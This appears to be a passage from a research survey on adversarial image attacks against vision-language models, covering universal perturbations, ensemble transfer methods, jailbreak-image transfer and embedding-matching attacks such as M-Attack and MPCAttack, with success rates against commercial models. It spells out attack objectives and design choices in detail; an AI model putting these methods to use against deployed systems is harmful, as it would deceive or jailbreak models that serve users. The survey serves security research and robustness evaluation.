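With one training image, the perturbation has an effect of 3.16 on that image but only 0.32 on new ones. With nine images the values are 1.41 and 0.71, and with 100 they are 1.04 and 0.96. Adding images increases the effect on new photographs, but never beyond 1, the effect of the shared part alone. The attacker loses about two thirds of the effect available on any single image. Real gradients are less regular, but the example shows why success on training images can fall while success on new ones rises.

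Luo and colleagues' results apply to the one-image case. When they changed both the prompt and the photograph, CroPA's success rates were all near zero. They suggested optimising over more images. The replication tried this with an easier, untargeted goal, counting any answer that differed from the model's usual one as a success, but one perturbation still succeeded on only 44% of tests with unseen images.

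Mixing the training images raised the attack's success rate. SCMix, which blends two random crops of the same photograph and then adds a faint trace of a second photograph, raised it to 71%. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, reached 56%. Both methods keep changing the details of each image, so the perturbation can depend on them less.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because *Revisiting CroPA* reports the best rate reached at any point in the optimisation. The highest rate for any kind of prompt, 95% for captioning with SCMix, is also easy to overrate because even a harmless rewording counts as a success.

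Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models*, used a shared perturbation for a different purpose. Their attack makes a VLM repeat itself until it reaches its length limit, which wastes the operator's computing time. For a single image, the target output is the first words of the model's normal answer, with the last of these words repeated five more times. Once the model starts repeating itself, it usually continues on its own.

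With a budget of 0.02, this worked on 78% to 100% of 50 ImageNet photographs, depending on which of seven VLMs was the target. The average answer, originally 34 to 197 tokens long, grew to more than 2,000. Making the model repeat a phrase instead of a word was harder and succeeded 16% to 72% of the time.

Gao and colleagues attack a batch of images with one perturbation by averaging the images' losses. Each image apparently keeps its own target text, because the text starts with the model's normal answer to that image. The targets share only a behaviour, endless repetition. In the published examples, they use one perturbation on three images of the same category. They call this attack universal, but they describe no test on images outside the batch, so it isn't universal in the sense used here.

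### Models that read several images

When a VLM compares several images in one request, an attacker may control only some of them. *LAMP* therefore trains two universal perturbations and adds them to two of the images. The attacker has full access to one model, Mantis-CLIP, and optimises the perturbations on 17,000 sets of images and text with a budget of 12/255.

The objective combines five losses. One lowers the probability of the correct answer, and two others push the language model's internal vectors and attention patterns away from their normal values. The remaining two are specific to inputs with several images. The "contagious" loss is

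$$\ell_{\text{contagious}} = -\,\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\text{layers, heads}}\ \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{altered}} A_{ij}.$$

L is the number of layers, H is the number of attention heads (parallel attention calculations) in each layer, and A_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j. Minimising this loss makes tokens from clean images and text draw more of their information from the altered images, so an altered image can affect how the model interprets images the attacker did not alter. The last loss weakens the connection between an image and its label, such as "image 2", so that the attack depends less on the order of the images.

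Mantis-CLIP answered wrongly in 71.9% of tests under the attack, averaged over five benchmarks, compared with 51.5% under the best earlier attack. Six other open models, which were not used in the optimisation, had error rates between 72% and 80%. Any wrong answer counts as a success for the attack, including mistakes a model would have made anyway, which may help explain why these models appeared just as vulnerable. On NLVR2, where the model judges whether a statement about two photographs is true, the error rate averaged 59.7% over all seven models, while random guessing would be wrong half the time.

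One of the earlier attacks, from *One Perturbation Is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), trains a generator to produce universal perturbations for both images and text. In *LAMP*'s tests on Mantis-CLIP, it succeeded 49% of the time on a benchmark with several images per question and 46% on one with single images, compared with 70% and 68% for *LAMP*. Fang and colleagues designed their attack for CLIP-type pretrained models, so tests on VLMs that answer in text put it at a disadvantage.

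*LAMP*'s lead on single images also suggests that most of its advantage doesn't come from the losses designed for several images. On the first of these benchmarks, the version with all five losses succeeded 73% of the time, and versions with only three succeeded 67% to 69% of the time.

Using two perturbations instead of one clearly helped, but a third or fourth added little. The attack worked best on the first two images in the input and slightly less well on the last two. We would expect this if the effect spreads through attention. A token in these language models can attend only to earlier tokens, so an altered image at the end can't affect how the model processes the clean images before it.

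### Different tasks, and changes to the text

A perturbation that must disrupt several tasks can't rely on a loss specific to one kind of answer. In *VLATTACK*, Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023) used a loss that doesn't depend on the answer. Minimizing this loss reduces the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for the clean and altered images at every block of the network. They applied it to five models and six tasks, including answering questions, captioning and locating objects. The loss is the same for every task, but each image gets its own perturbation.

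The attacker has full access to a public pretrained model and tries to fool versions that others have trained further for a particular task. If changing the image fails, the attacker replaces one word of the text with a similar one. If that fails too, the attacker tries the most promising word changes in turn and continues to optimise the image for each. Changes to the image were limited to 16/255, or 4/255 for locating objects. Each test used 5,000 examples that the model answered correctly before the attack.

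| Model and task | Image only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, answering questions | 65% | 17% | 78% |
| BLIP, answering questions | 25% | 21% | 49% |
| BLIP, judging statements about two images | 27% | 33% | 53% |
| OFA, answering questions | 54% | 10% | 79% |
| Unitab, locating objects | 90% | 14% | 94% |

Some improvement is inevitable, because the combined attack succeeds if any of its stages does. If the image and text attacks failed independently, trying both would succeed on about 41% of BLIP's questions and 59% of OFA's. The combined attack actually succeeded on 49% and 79%, so optimising the image together with the changed text probably helped as well.

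The attack was less successful by human judgment than by the automatic count. Yin and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each of 650 ViLT answers suited the original picture and question. The majority called 44% of the answers definitely wrong and 47% definitely correct, so many of the changed answers were apparently still acceptable.

*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* goes further by using the same image and text perturbations for all inputs and tasks. The image perturbation repeats a small textured patch across the picture, and the text perturbation shifts the prompt's embeddings. The paper describes an attacker who can only query the model and estimate gradients from its answers. But an attacker who can only send the prompt as text cannot shift its embeddings directly, so the attack requires more access than this description suggests.

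The paper says that it aligns the gradients of the two perturbations so that they reinforce each other. It adds this term to the loss:

$$\mathcal R = \big\|\nabla_{\delta_v}\ell \cdot \nabla_{\delta_t}\ell\big\|_2,$$

where δᵥ is the image perturbation and δₜ the text perturbation. As printed, the formula can't do this. The optimiser minimises the term, which pushes the product towards zero, and vectors with a product of zero are at right angles, not aligned. The two gradients also have different numbers of entries, so their product isn't defined without a further step.

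The main results are average similarities between the model's answer and the target "I am sorry", not success rates. On LLaVA with generated pictures, unaltered inputs scored 0.42. Perturbing only the image raised this to 0.69, and perturbing only the text raised it to 0.68. Perturbing both scored 0.79 without joint optimisation and 0.87 with it. Across tasks, the full attack's scores ranged from 0.84 for classification to 0.90 for questions about the particular picture.

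The main comparison gives reason to doubt these numbers, which would otherwise support joint optimisation. It covers four models on three datasets, with four kinds of prompt for each. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the new attack beats the strongest baseline by exactly 0.050 on every kind of prompt. Separate measurements would almost never produce such a pattern. The paper also gives the image budget as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another.

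The paper does report one comparison of success rates with CroPA. On Flamingo, with the target "I am sorry", the new attack succeeded 89% of the time and CroPA 83%. Unlike CroPA, the new attack also changes the prompt, so this result doesn't show that a universal image perturbation can match one made for a single photograph.

### Which kind of variety costs most

Perturbations seem to transfer less well to new photographs than to new prompts, at least when they must be faint. With CroPA, a perturbation made for one photograph forced an exact answer from Flamingo in 74% of tests with new prompts. In the replication, a perturbation optimised over many photographs changed the answer in only 44% of tests on unseen photographs, or 71% with mixing, even though any change counted as a success.

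A more visible perturbation can reduce this drawback. With two targets, Li and colleagues' border usually made the model output the intended word on new images, although these images came from categories that the attacker had prepared for.

How much changing the task weakens an attack depends on the model. On Flamingo, CroPA's success rate was 64 percentage points lower for captioning requests than for questions about the particular picture, while on BLIP-2 it was no lower. However, the two tests used different numbers of training prompts. No experiment described here varies prompts, images and tasks separately while keeping the model, target and budget fixed, so a more exact ranking isn't possible from these results.

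## Experiments on transfer between open models

In experiments on open models, transfer ranges from complete failure to success on most images, depending partly on how the attack combines its surrogate models.

### Momentum and averaging

The simplest ensemble attack averages the surrogates' losses and runs PGD on the average. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, improved its transfer with a method called MI-FGSM (momentum iterative fast gradient sign method). It replaces the current gradient with a running total:

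$$m_{k+1} = \mu\, m_k + \frac{\nabla_\delta\,\ell}{\|\nabla_\delta\,\ell\|_1}, \qquad \delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_k - \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(m_{k+1})\big).$$

The factor μ sets how much of the previous running total carries over. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradient for one colour value is +2, −1, +2 and −1 over four steps. PGD moves the value down, up, down and up, so it ends where it started. The running totals are 2, 1, 3 and 2, which are all positive, so MI-FGSM lowers the value at every step.

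Dong and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 16/255. Perturbations optimised on Inception-v3 in ten ordinary steps fooled it every time, but fooled three other classifiers only 20% of the time on average. A single large step fooled those three 27% of the time, so the extra steps had apparently fitted the perturbation too closely to Inception-v3. Adding momentum to the ten steps raised the rate to 44%. Dong and colleagues suggest that momentum carries the perturbation past small regions where only one model fails. They also offer a simpler explanation, that steadier steps add up to a larger perturbation.

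They then attacked three classifiers together and tested the result on a fourth. Averaging the classifiers' logits (the scores a model computes before converting them to probabilities) worked best, with 79% success on the fourth classifier. Averaging probabilities gave 75% and averaging losses 73%.

The gradients may explain this ranking. In an untargeted attack with cross-entropy, each model's gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability it gives the correct label. A model that is 99% sure of that label gets a weight of 0.01, while one that the attack has already pushed down to 10% gets 0.90. Averaging the losses therefore gives the most weight to models that are already fooled, whereas averaging the logits weights all models equally. In a targeted attack, p is the probability of the target, so averaging the losses instead gives the most weight to models that are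 not yet fooled. The ranking of the three methods may therefore not hold for targeted attacks.

Targeted transfer was poor even with momentum. Dong and colleagues optimised images against an ensemble of six classifiers with a very large perturbation budget of 48/255. The attack produced the target label at least 99.5% of the time on the ensemble, but only 11% to 18% of the time on a seventh classifier with ordinary training, and less than 1% if the seventh had been trained to resist attacks.

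### The common weakness method

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, looked for properties of a perturbation that might predict transfer. They approximate each model's loss near its closest optimum pᵢ, the nearby perturbation that works best on that model:

$$\ell_i(\delta) \approx \ell_i(p_i) + \tfrac12\,(\delta-p_i)^{\top} H_i\,(\delta-p_i).$$

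H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. The extra loss is small if δ is close to pᵢ or if the loss is flat around pᵢ. With a single colour value, for example, missing an unseen model's optimum by 2 adds 8 to the loss if the curvature is 4, but only 1 if it is 0.5. The common weakness attack (CWA) therefore searches for a perturbation in a flat region close to every surrogate's optimum.

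Each round of CWA begins with a small step that raises the ensemble's loss. Starting from this worse point favours regions where neighbouring perturbations also work. The attack then takes one small step for each surrogate in turn, and the total movement over the round becomes the update.

Taking the surrogates in turn differs slightly from averaging their gradients, because the step for one surrogate changes the gradient of the next. With two surrogates and a step size of β, the movement averaged over both possible orders is, to second order,

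$$-\beta\,(g_1+g_2) + \tfrac{\beta^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2).$$

The first term is the ordinary step on the summed loss. The second moves the perturbation towards points where the two gradients agree. If the gradients cancel, an ordinary optimiser stops, but the second term can keep the perturbation moving if the two losses have different curvature. CWA also scales each gradient to the same length, which encourages high cosine similarity between the gradients and prevents either surrogate from dominating.

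Chen and colleagues used five ResNets and one transformer (a network based on self-attention) as surrogates to attack 31 other classifiers. On an unseen transformer, the part of CWA that aligns gradients raised the success rate by nearly 30 percentage points over MI-FGSM. They explain that with plain averaging, the five ResNets outweigh the one surrogate that resembles the attacked model.

They also made a universal patch that hides people from object detectors, using two detectors as surrogates. On six unseen detectors, the average detection score was 37 out of 100 with averaged losses and 12 with CWA. The CWA patch even beat patches made for each surrogate alone, perhaps because a patch that has to work on new photographs also benefits from a flat region.

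Later work often combines CWA with the spectrum simulation attack (SSA), which gets more variety from the same surrogates. Long, Zhang and colleagues introduced SSA in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* (2022). They observed that different classifiers tend to use the same parts of a picture but rely on different frequencies, meaning coarse shapes or fine detail. At each step, SSA makes several versions of the picture by adding a little noise and randomly strengthening or weakening each frequency, then averages the surrogate's gradients over these versions. Because the surrogate responds to each version somewhat differently, the average imitates an ensemble of models that rely on different frequencies.

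### Jailbreaks that do not transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a family of VLMs built from different combinations of vision encoders, language models and training data. This let them check whether attacks transfer better between models that share a component.

Each attack optimised a whole image to jailbreak the VLM. The image could start as noise or a photograph, and the method set no perturbation budget. Another language model rated the answers on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a score from 0% to 100%. They also measured the cross-entropy of the target answers.

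The first experiments attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Every attack succeeded on the model it was optimised on in fewer than 500 steps, and worked with prompts not used in the optimisation. None transferred meaningfully to another VLM. This held whether or not the two VLMs shared a vision encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had received safety training.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried three ensembles of eight VLMs. Jailbreaking all eight took about as many steps as jailbreaking one and reached the same cross-entropy. Each image jailbroke every model in its ensemble but none outside it, even when the optimisation continued for much longer. Cancelling gradients can't explain the failure to transfer, since the optimisation succeeded on all eight models at once.

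Fort, by contrast, could control fewer images as the ensemble grew. Fort's perturbation had 3,072 colour values and had to give 128 images their own random labels, which left 24 values per image. The jailbreak images had 786,432 colour values and a single goal across all eight VLMs. With so many values to adjust, adding models may make the attack only slightly harder. Fort also stopped after 500 steps, so the larger ensembles may only have needed more time.

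Attacks did transfer between VLMs that were nearly the same. Schaeffer and colleagues took four VLMs that started with identical components, optimized an image to attack the one with the least training data, and tested it on the other three, which had received additional data. The scores of those three rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model.

An image made to attack a VLM that had completed one pass through its training data became steadily less effective as that VLM trained further. After three passes, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues mention that scores can vary by 10 points through random sampling alone, so the attack may have had little effect by then.

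Finally, they collected nine of these closely related models, optimized the attack on eight and tested it on the ninth. For eight of the nine possible targets, transfer improved as the ensemble grew from one model to two to eight, and with eight it came close to the highest score the test allowed. An attacker might be in this position if a company had fine-tuned a public VLM and the attacker could find or make many similar versions.

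The exception was a VLM to which no attack transferred, although it had started from the same encoder and language model as its relatives. Its developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model, a stage its relatives had skipped. This is the main reason Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that transfer depends on how the encoder and language model are connected. They have no measure of similarity, so they can't predict which models are similar enough for attacks to transfer.

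Schaeffer and colleagues used a standard optimiser and a plain sum of losses, without CWA or SSA. They acknowledge that a different optimisation might have changed their findings. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that transfers better in this setting.

### Pixels and internal vectors

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the idea that attacks on a model's input can transfer while attacks on its internal representation usually can't. They began with ten small classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. To move images of one category to one wrong label, they added a universal perturbation either to the pixels or to the vectors at one of four layers inside the network.

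The pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other classifiers as on those used in the optimisation. The perturbations to internal layers lost most of their effect, although some transferred from the earliest layer, where the networks may not yet have diverged much. Larger perturbations were more effective on the attacked networks but didn't transfer better.

Success on new classifiers did not seem to depend on whether the ensemble contained one, three, five or seven networks. These networks are similar, so additional surrogates may contribute almost nothing new. The perturbation limits, from 0.25 to 1.0, would also be very large if pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. The classifier experiment therefore supports the contrast between pixels and internal vectors better than any general claim about ensemble size.

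Gupta and colleagues optimised a sequence of vectors placed before a language model's prompt. The sequence rarely transferred between independently developed models, but it did transfer between 13 versions of one model fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time. The internal vectors for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between pairs of these versions, compared with below 0.05 between independent models.

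A second similarity measure, which compares the overall arrangement of the vectors, was less informative. It was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs, so high similarity on one measure is not enough to predict transfer.

Gupta and colleagues then returned to VLMs with an attack on ordinary input, optimising a text suffix on two Prismatic VLMs and testing it on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and was apparently higher when the VLMs shared a language model. The vision encoder seemed to make no difference, as expected in tests without images.

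Gupta and colleagues restored transfer for images by bypassing the encoder and projector. They took the vectors that the projector had produced for an image and optimised them directly against the language model. The altered vectors also jailbroke other VLMs. Gupta and colleagues conclude that differences between projectors block ordinary image attacks, while the language models are similar enough for attacks on these vectors to transfer.

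Their measurements complicate the claim that alignment restores transfer. Just after the projector, where the successful attack acts, no pair of VLMs represented ordinary images similarly. The image vectors became similar only in the language model's final layer, and only for VLMs that shared a language model. Perhaps related language models respond similarly to the same unusual vectors, even though their projectors would never produce the same vectors from a photograph. An attacker who can only submit pictures couldn't use this method, since there may be no picture that produces the required vectors in every VLM.

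### Scaling to 64 surrogates

More surrogates clearly helped in the experiments of Liu and colleagues (2024), who used up to 64 ImageNet classifiers of many different designs. They altered 100 photographs with a budget of 8/255, using CWA and SSA together, and tried to make seven unseen classifiers report a cat, car, ship, deer or bird. The attack's success rate roughly followed

$$\mathrm{ASR} = a\,\log T + C,$$

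where T is the number of surrogates and a and C are constants fitted to the results. Every doubling of the ensemble then adds the same number of percentage points. If one surrogate gives 10% and each doubling adds 8 points, then 8 surrogates give 34% and 64 give 58%. The next 8 points would take another 64 surrogates. The line must also flatten eventually, because success can't exceed 100%.

The fitted lines were typically off by 5 to 6 percentage points. With few surrogates, success depended heavily on which ones the researchers chose. They also fitted the loss with straight lines against log T, but they describe it as falling exponentially with T. A straight line against log T means the loss falls by the same amount each time T doubles, which is much slower than an exponential decline.

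Untargeted attacks succeeded almost every time at larger budgets, so the researchers had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to see the trend. Targeted attacks also transferred much better here than in Dong and colleagues' tests, where the same kind of attack succeeded only 11% to 18% of the time with six times the budget. In one comparison on three unseen classifiers, with cars and ships as targets, CWA with SSA succeeded 67% of the time on average, and CWA with momentum but no SSA succeeded 53% of the time. The classifiers and target labels differ from those in Dong and colleagues' tests, so the improvement can't be attributed to the algorithms alone.

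The gain from adding surrogates depended on the optimiser. With MI-FGSM, the averaged gradient shrank towards zero in ensembles of up to 30 models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to gradient conflict and suggest that the gradients of ordinary classifiers point in nearly random directions.

Random directions can't be the whole explanation, because the average of 30 equally long gradients at right angles to one another would still be 18% as long as each one. A short gradient also doesn't stop MI-FGSM by itself, since the method rescales the gradient and then uses only the signs. The problem must be the gradient's direction, which becomes unreliable when large opposing parts nearly cancel. CWA and another method designed to reduce this variation did not stall. MI-FGSM still improved with more surrogates, but more slowly and without following the straight line.

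Images made with the same 64 classifiers also transferred to classifiers with defences. Large ensembles raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points over small ones on two classifiers trained to resist attacks. The gain was over 30 points against DiffPure, which uses an image generator to clean the picture before classification, and over 70 points against a defence that removes noise with a trained network.

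The results were weaker on open VLMs than on classifiers. Liu and colleagues gave the images to LLaVA-1.5, DeepSeek-VL and Phi-3-vision and used GPT-4 to check whether each model's description mentioned the target. An attack failed if the description also mentioned noise or poor image quality. All three VLMs resisted attacks from small ensembles. Success grew with log T, but the rate varied widely by model and target, and Phi-3-vision was the most resistant. The stricter test may explain part of the difference from classifiers, which only have to choose a label.

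### Replacing classifiers with CLIP encoders

Liu and colleagues obtained much higher success on VLMs with only 12 surrogates, all CLIP-type vision encoders. The attack moved each photograph's embedding towards that of a target picture instead of raising the probability of a label. Success again grew with log T. They tested six commercial VLMs and three open ones, all from 2023 or 2024. The next table gives the share of descriptions that mentioned the target, with averages over all five targets.

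| Model | Average, 8/255 | Average, 16/255 | Cat, 16/255 | Car, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% | 99% | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 86% | 99% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% | 91% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% | 92% | 50% |
| Hunyuan-Vision | 47% | 84% | 95% | 53% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58% | 86% | 98% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 90B (open) | 38% | 79% | 88% | 48% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 39% | 78% | 88% | 49% |
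| DeepSeek-VL 7B (open) | 44% | 84% | 96% | 52% |

This test ignores complaints about image quality. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, it gave success rates about 10 percentage points higher than the stricter test, under which the rate was still above 30% for most targets. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the models mentioned a cat or a car in the unaltered photographs, so the attack may not have caused some of the successes.

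The paper's headline figure of more than 90% for GPT-4o holds for cats, ships and birds, but the rate for cars was only 52%. The rates for individual models also don't show how often one image deceived all nine. For cats, the share of images that did so could be between 46% and 88%, depending on how often the models failed on the same images. For cars, it can't exceed 42%, because that was the rate for Claude.

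As the classifier ensembles grew, the perturbations looked more like their targets. With a budget of 64/255, they contained recognisable fur, antlers and tyres. This fits the idea that ensembles help an attacker find shared features. The resemblance also makes success at large budgets less surprising, because when a picture visibly contains fur and cat-like features, any competent model's mention of a cat is partly justified.

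### Why some attacks transfer and others do not

The number of surrogates explains little of the difference in results between these studies. Schaeffer and colleagues failed to achieve transfer with eight VLMs, while Liu and colleagues succeeded with only slightly more surrogates, 12 encoders. A looser perturbation limit doesn't explain the difference either, because Schaeffer and colleagues set no limit on how far their jailbreak images could differ from a natural picture.

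The goals differ more, since Liu and colleagues' attack can exploit what nearly every vision model has learned about cats, while a jailbreak may have to rely on the unusual embeddings discussed earlier. But the jailbreak goal can't be the only obstacle, because according to Schaeffer and colleagues, images that earlier researchers optimised for other purposes on two VLMs did not transfer either.

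This suggests the choice of loss matters too. Schaeffer and colleagues computed the loss from the language model's output and rewarded any image that produced the right words, while Liu and colleagues computed it at the encoder and rewarded resemblance to a real target picture. Developers often build VLMs on public encoders similar to the ones in this ensemble, so the attacked models, though described as unseen, may have been partly familiar. The tight budget and SSA's random changes also restrict the attack in the way Schaeffer and colleagues thought might be necessary.

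Some of the gap comes from how success is measured. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer mentions a cat once, while a jailbreak needs a complete and useful answer. Loose tests can also make attacks seem to transfer when they don't. Schaeffer and colleagues examined a paper that reported transferable jailbreaks but had counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. When they gave the same VLM one of the paper's example prompts without an image, they received almost the same answer. Their own failures to transfer jailbreaks don't seem to come from an overly strict threshold, because neither the graded ratings nor the cross-entropy improved much on unseen models.

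No experiment described here varies these factors one at a time. A direct test would use the same surrogates and the same unseen VLMs for both goals, and compute the loss once at the encoder and once at the output.

Recent papers disagree about how difficult transfer is. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), which studies CLIP-type models, describes transfer to unseen models as limited and attributes this to attacks that search too narrowly and overfit their surrogates. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* reports that its universal perturbations transferred better to other VLMs than to other datasets, but its results are suspiciously regular, so they are weak evidence that transfer across models is easier than transfer across datasets.

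## Tests on commercial models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private, so an attacker who wants to deceive GPT-4o or Claude has to optimise an image on public models and then upload it. Most of these attacks optimise the image on several public vision encoders, without a language model, until the encoders represent it much as they represent a picture of something else.

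### The objective most of these attacks share

The attacker picks a target image $x_t$, such as a dog on a beach, and M public encoders, most of them versions of CLIP. The simplest form of the objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos\big(E_m(x+\delta),\,E_m(x_t)\big).$$

Each cosine similarity compares the embeddings of the altered photograph and the target image in one encoder. The attacker averages these similarities and follows the gradient of the average with ordinary PGD steps. This is like attacking many models with one target output, except that the output is an embedding.

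The objective contains no words, so the attack aims to change the meaning of the model's description, not to produce an exact sentence. If the attack transfers, the commercial model's encoder places a photograph of a street crossing near pictures of dogs on beaches, and the language model describes the result in its own words. "A brown dog runs along the shore" and "a puppy is playing in the sand" would both count as successes. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) first state the harder problem of finding a perturbation that makes the model output a given text. They call this problem intractable and instead look for a picture that matches the text, which they use as the target image.

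### AttackVLM and the study of Bard

Zhao, Pang and colleagues introduced AttackVLM in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). Its surrogates were CLIP and BLIP, another model trained on images and captions. Li, Zhao and colleagues write that AttackVLM showed that matching the altered photograph to a target image works better than matching it to a target text, and that later attacks used this principle.

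In the same year, Dong, Chen and colleagues attacked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* Their attack, which combined CWA with SSA, succeeded 22% of the time, and Bard rejected 5% of the images.

AttackVLM and the combination of CWA and SSA both did poorly when Li, Zhao and colleagues tested them on newer models with a perturbation budget of 16/255. AttackVLM, with a single CLIP encoder as its surrogate, succeeded on 2% of images against GPT-4o and at most 1% against Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. CWA with SSA succeeded on 9%, 4% and 5% respectively. The best older method was AnyAttack, with 42%, 48% and 23%.

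### M-Attack

Li, Zhao and colleagues published their own method, M-Attack, in March 2025. They first examined failed perturbations, whose values were distributed nearly uniformly and formed no clear details. The commercial models often detected something odd but did not recognise the target. Between 6% and 29% of the failed attacks on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 led to vague descriptions with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", as did between 45% and 76% of those on Gemini 2.0. The researchers concluded that the perturbations lacked semantic detail, meaning local features that a hidden model could recognise as part of the target.

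M-Attack matches random crops of the altered photograph to the target image. At each step, it takes a crop covering between half and all of the photograph and enlarges it to full size. It usually does the same to the target image. It then adjusts the perturbation to raise the cosine similarity between the two, averaged over the surrogates. Over 300 steps, the perturbation has to resemble the target in many different crops.

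This also explains why the changes gather near the centre. If the crops are square, one that covers half the picture has sides 71% as long as the picture's, so wherever it lies, it includes the middle 41% of the width and height. Every crop therefore contains the central 17% of the picture, while very few contain a given corner.

Li, Zhao and colleagues compared matching cropped images with matching whole images. Whole-image matching achieved the highest similarity to the target on the surrogates but the lowest success on the commercial models, as overfitting to the surrogates would predict. Cropping the photograph accounted for most of the improvement, and cropping the target image added little. Rotating or shifting the photograph, which also removes part of it, worked fairly well in place of cropping, but changing its colours did not.

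However, crops that are too small make the attack less successful. When they covered only 10% to 40% of the picture, success fell to 57% on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude 3.5.

The three surrogates are CLIP encoders that cut images into patches 14, 16 and 32 pixels wide. The encoders with smaller patches contribute fine detail, and the 32-pixel one overall structure. Removing the 14-pixel encoder cut success on Gemini 2.0 from 78% to 39%. Removing the 32-pixel encoder cut success on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3% but barely changed it on the other two models. The best set of surrogates therefore depends on the model under attack, and an attacker who can't test the image first has to guess which set to use.

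The main tests used 100 photographs, each with its own perturbation. The commercial model described both the altered photograph and the target image, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.3 counted as a success. The last column gives a stricter measure, the share of descriptions that contained every keyword the researchers assigned to the target image.

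| Model | Success | All keywords |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 35% | 6% |

The paper's headline success rate of over 90% applies only to the three OpenAI models. An attacker who needed the same image to deceive GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 would succeed at most 29% of the time. Embedding attacks can still work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the scaling study, an attack using 12 encoders succeeded against it 73% of the time, counting any mention of the target object as a success.

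A smaller perturbation budget affected the models very differently. At 8/255, M-Attack still succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o, but only 46% on Gemini 2.0 and 5% on Claude 3.5. At 4/255, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%.

### FOA-Attack: matching local features

M-Attack reduces each crop to a single vector, which leaves out much of the information in individual patches. FOA-Attack, from 2025, also compares the patches. Jia, Qin and colleagues describe FOA-Attack as the earlier version of their method in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026).

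For each encoder, FOA-Attack sorts the patch vectors of the altered photograph into a few clusters and represents each cluster by its average. It does the same for the target image. In a picture of a dog on a beach, one cluster might stand for fur and another for sand. The attack then needs to decide which clusters to match, and uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. If $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between cluster i of the photograph and cluster j of the target, the local loss is

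$$\ell_{\text{local}} = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(1 - S_{ij}).$$

The transport plan P sets how much of cluster i to match with cluster j. The attacker minimises the distance between clusters, weighted by P, together with the distance between the whole-image vectors. FOA-Attack also adjusts how much weight each surrogate gets during the optimisation.

FOA-Attack was a modest improvement over M-Attack. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 1,000 photographs with a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5. FOA-Attack scored 6 percentage points higher than M-Attack on GPT-4o, 4 on Claude 3.5, 2 on GPT-5 and 1 on Gemini 2.0.

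### MPCAttack: encoders trained in different ways

Li, Xu and colleagues argue that surrogates with the same kind of training share biases. Their method, MPCAttack (March 2026), keeps three CLIP encoders and adds InternVL3-1B, a small VLM whose encoder was trained together with a language model, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. It also uses InternVL3 to describe the original photograph and the target image, and mixes CLIP's embeddings of these descriptions with its embeddings of the pictures. The loss pulls the altered photograph towards the target and pushes it away from the original.

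| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 57.6% | 67.6% | 49.2% | 3.5% |
| FOA-Attack | 63.9% | 69.3% | 50.4% | 7.3% |
| MPCAttack | 78.4% | 88.0% | 78.9% | 8.2% |

MPCAttack made Claude 3.5 describe the altered image differently from the original photograph in 67% of cases, but the description matched the target's meaning in only 8%. The other three models described the altered image differently in at least 97% of cases.

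All these rates come from comparing the model's description of the altered photograph with its own description of the target image. When Li, Xu and colleagues used photographs with human captions and compared the models' answers with those captions, MPCAttack's success dropped to 25% on GPT-5 and 13% on Gemini 2.0. They suggest that one short answer can't cover everything in five human captions.

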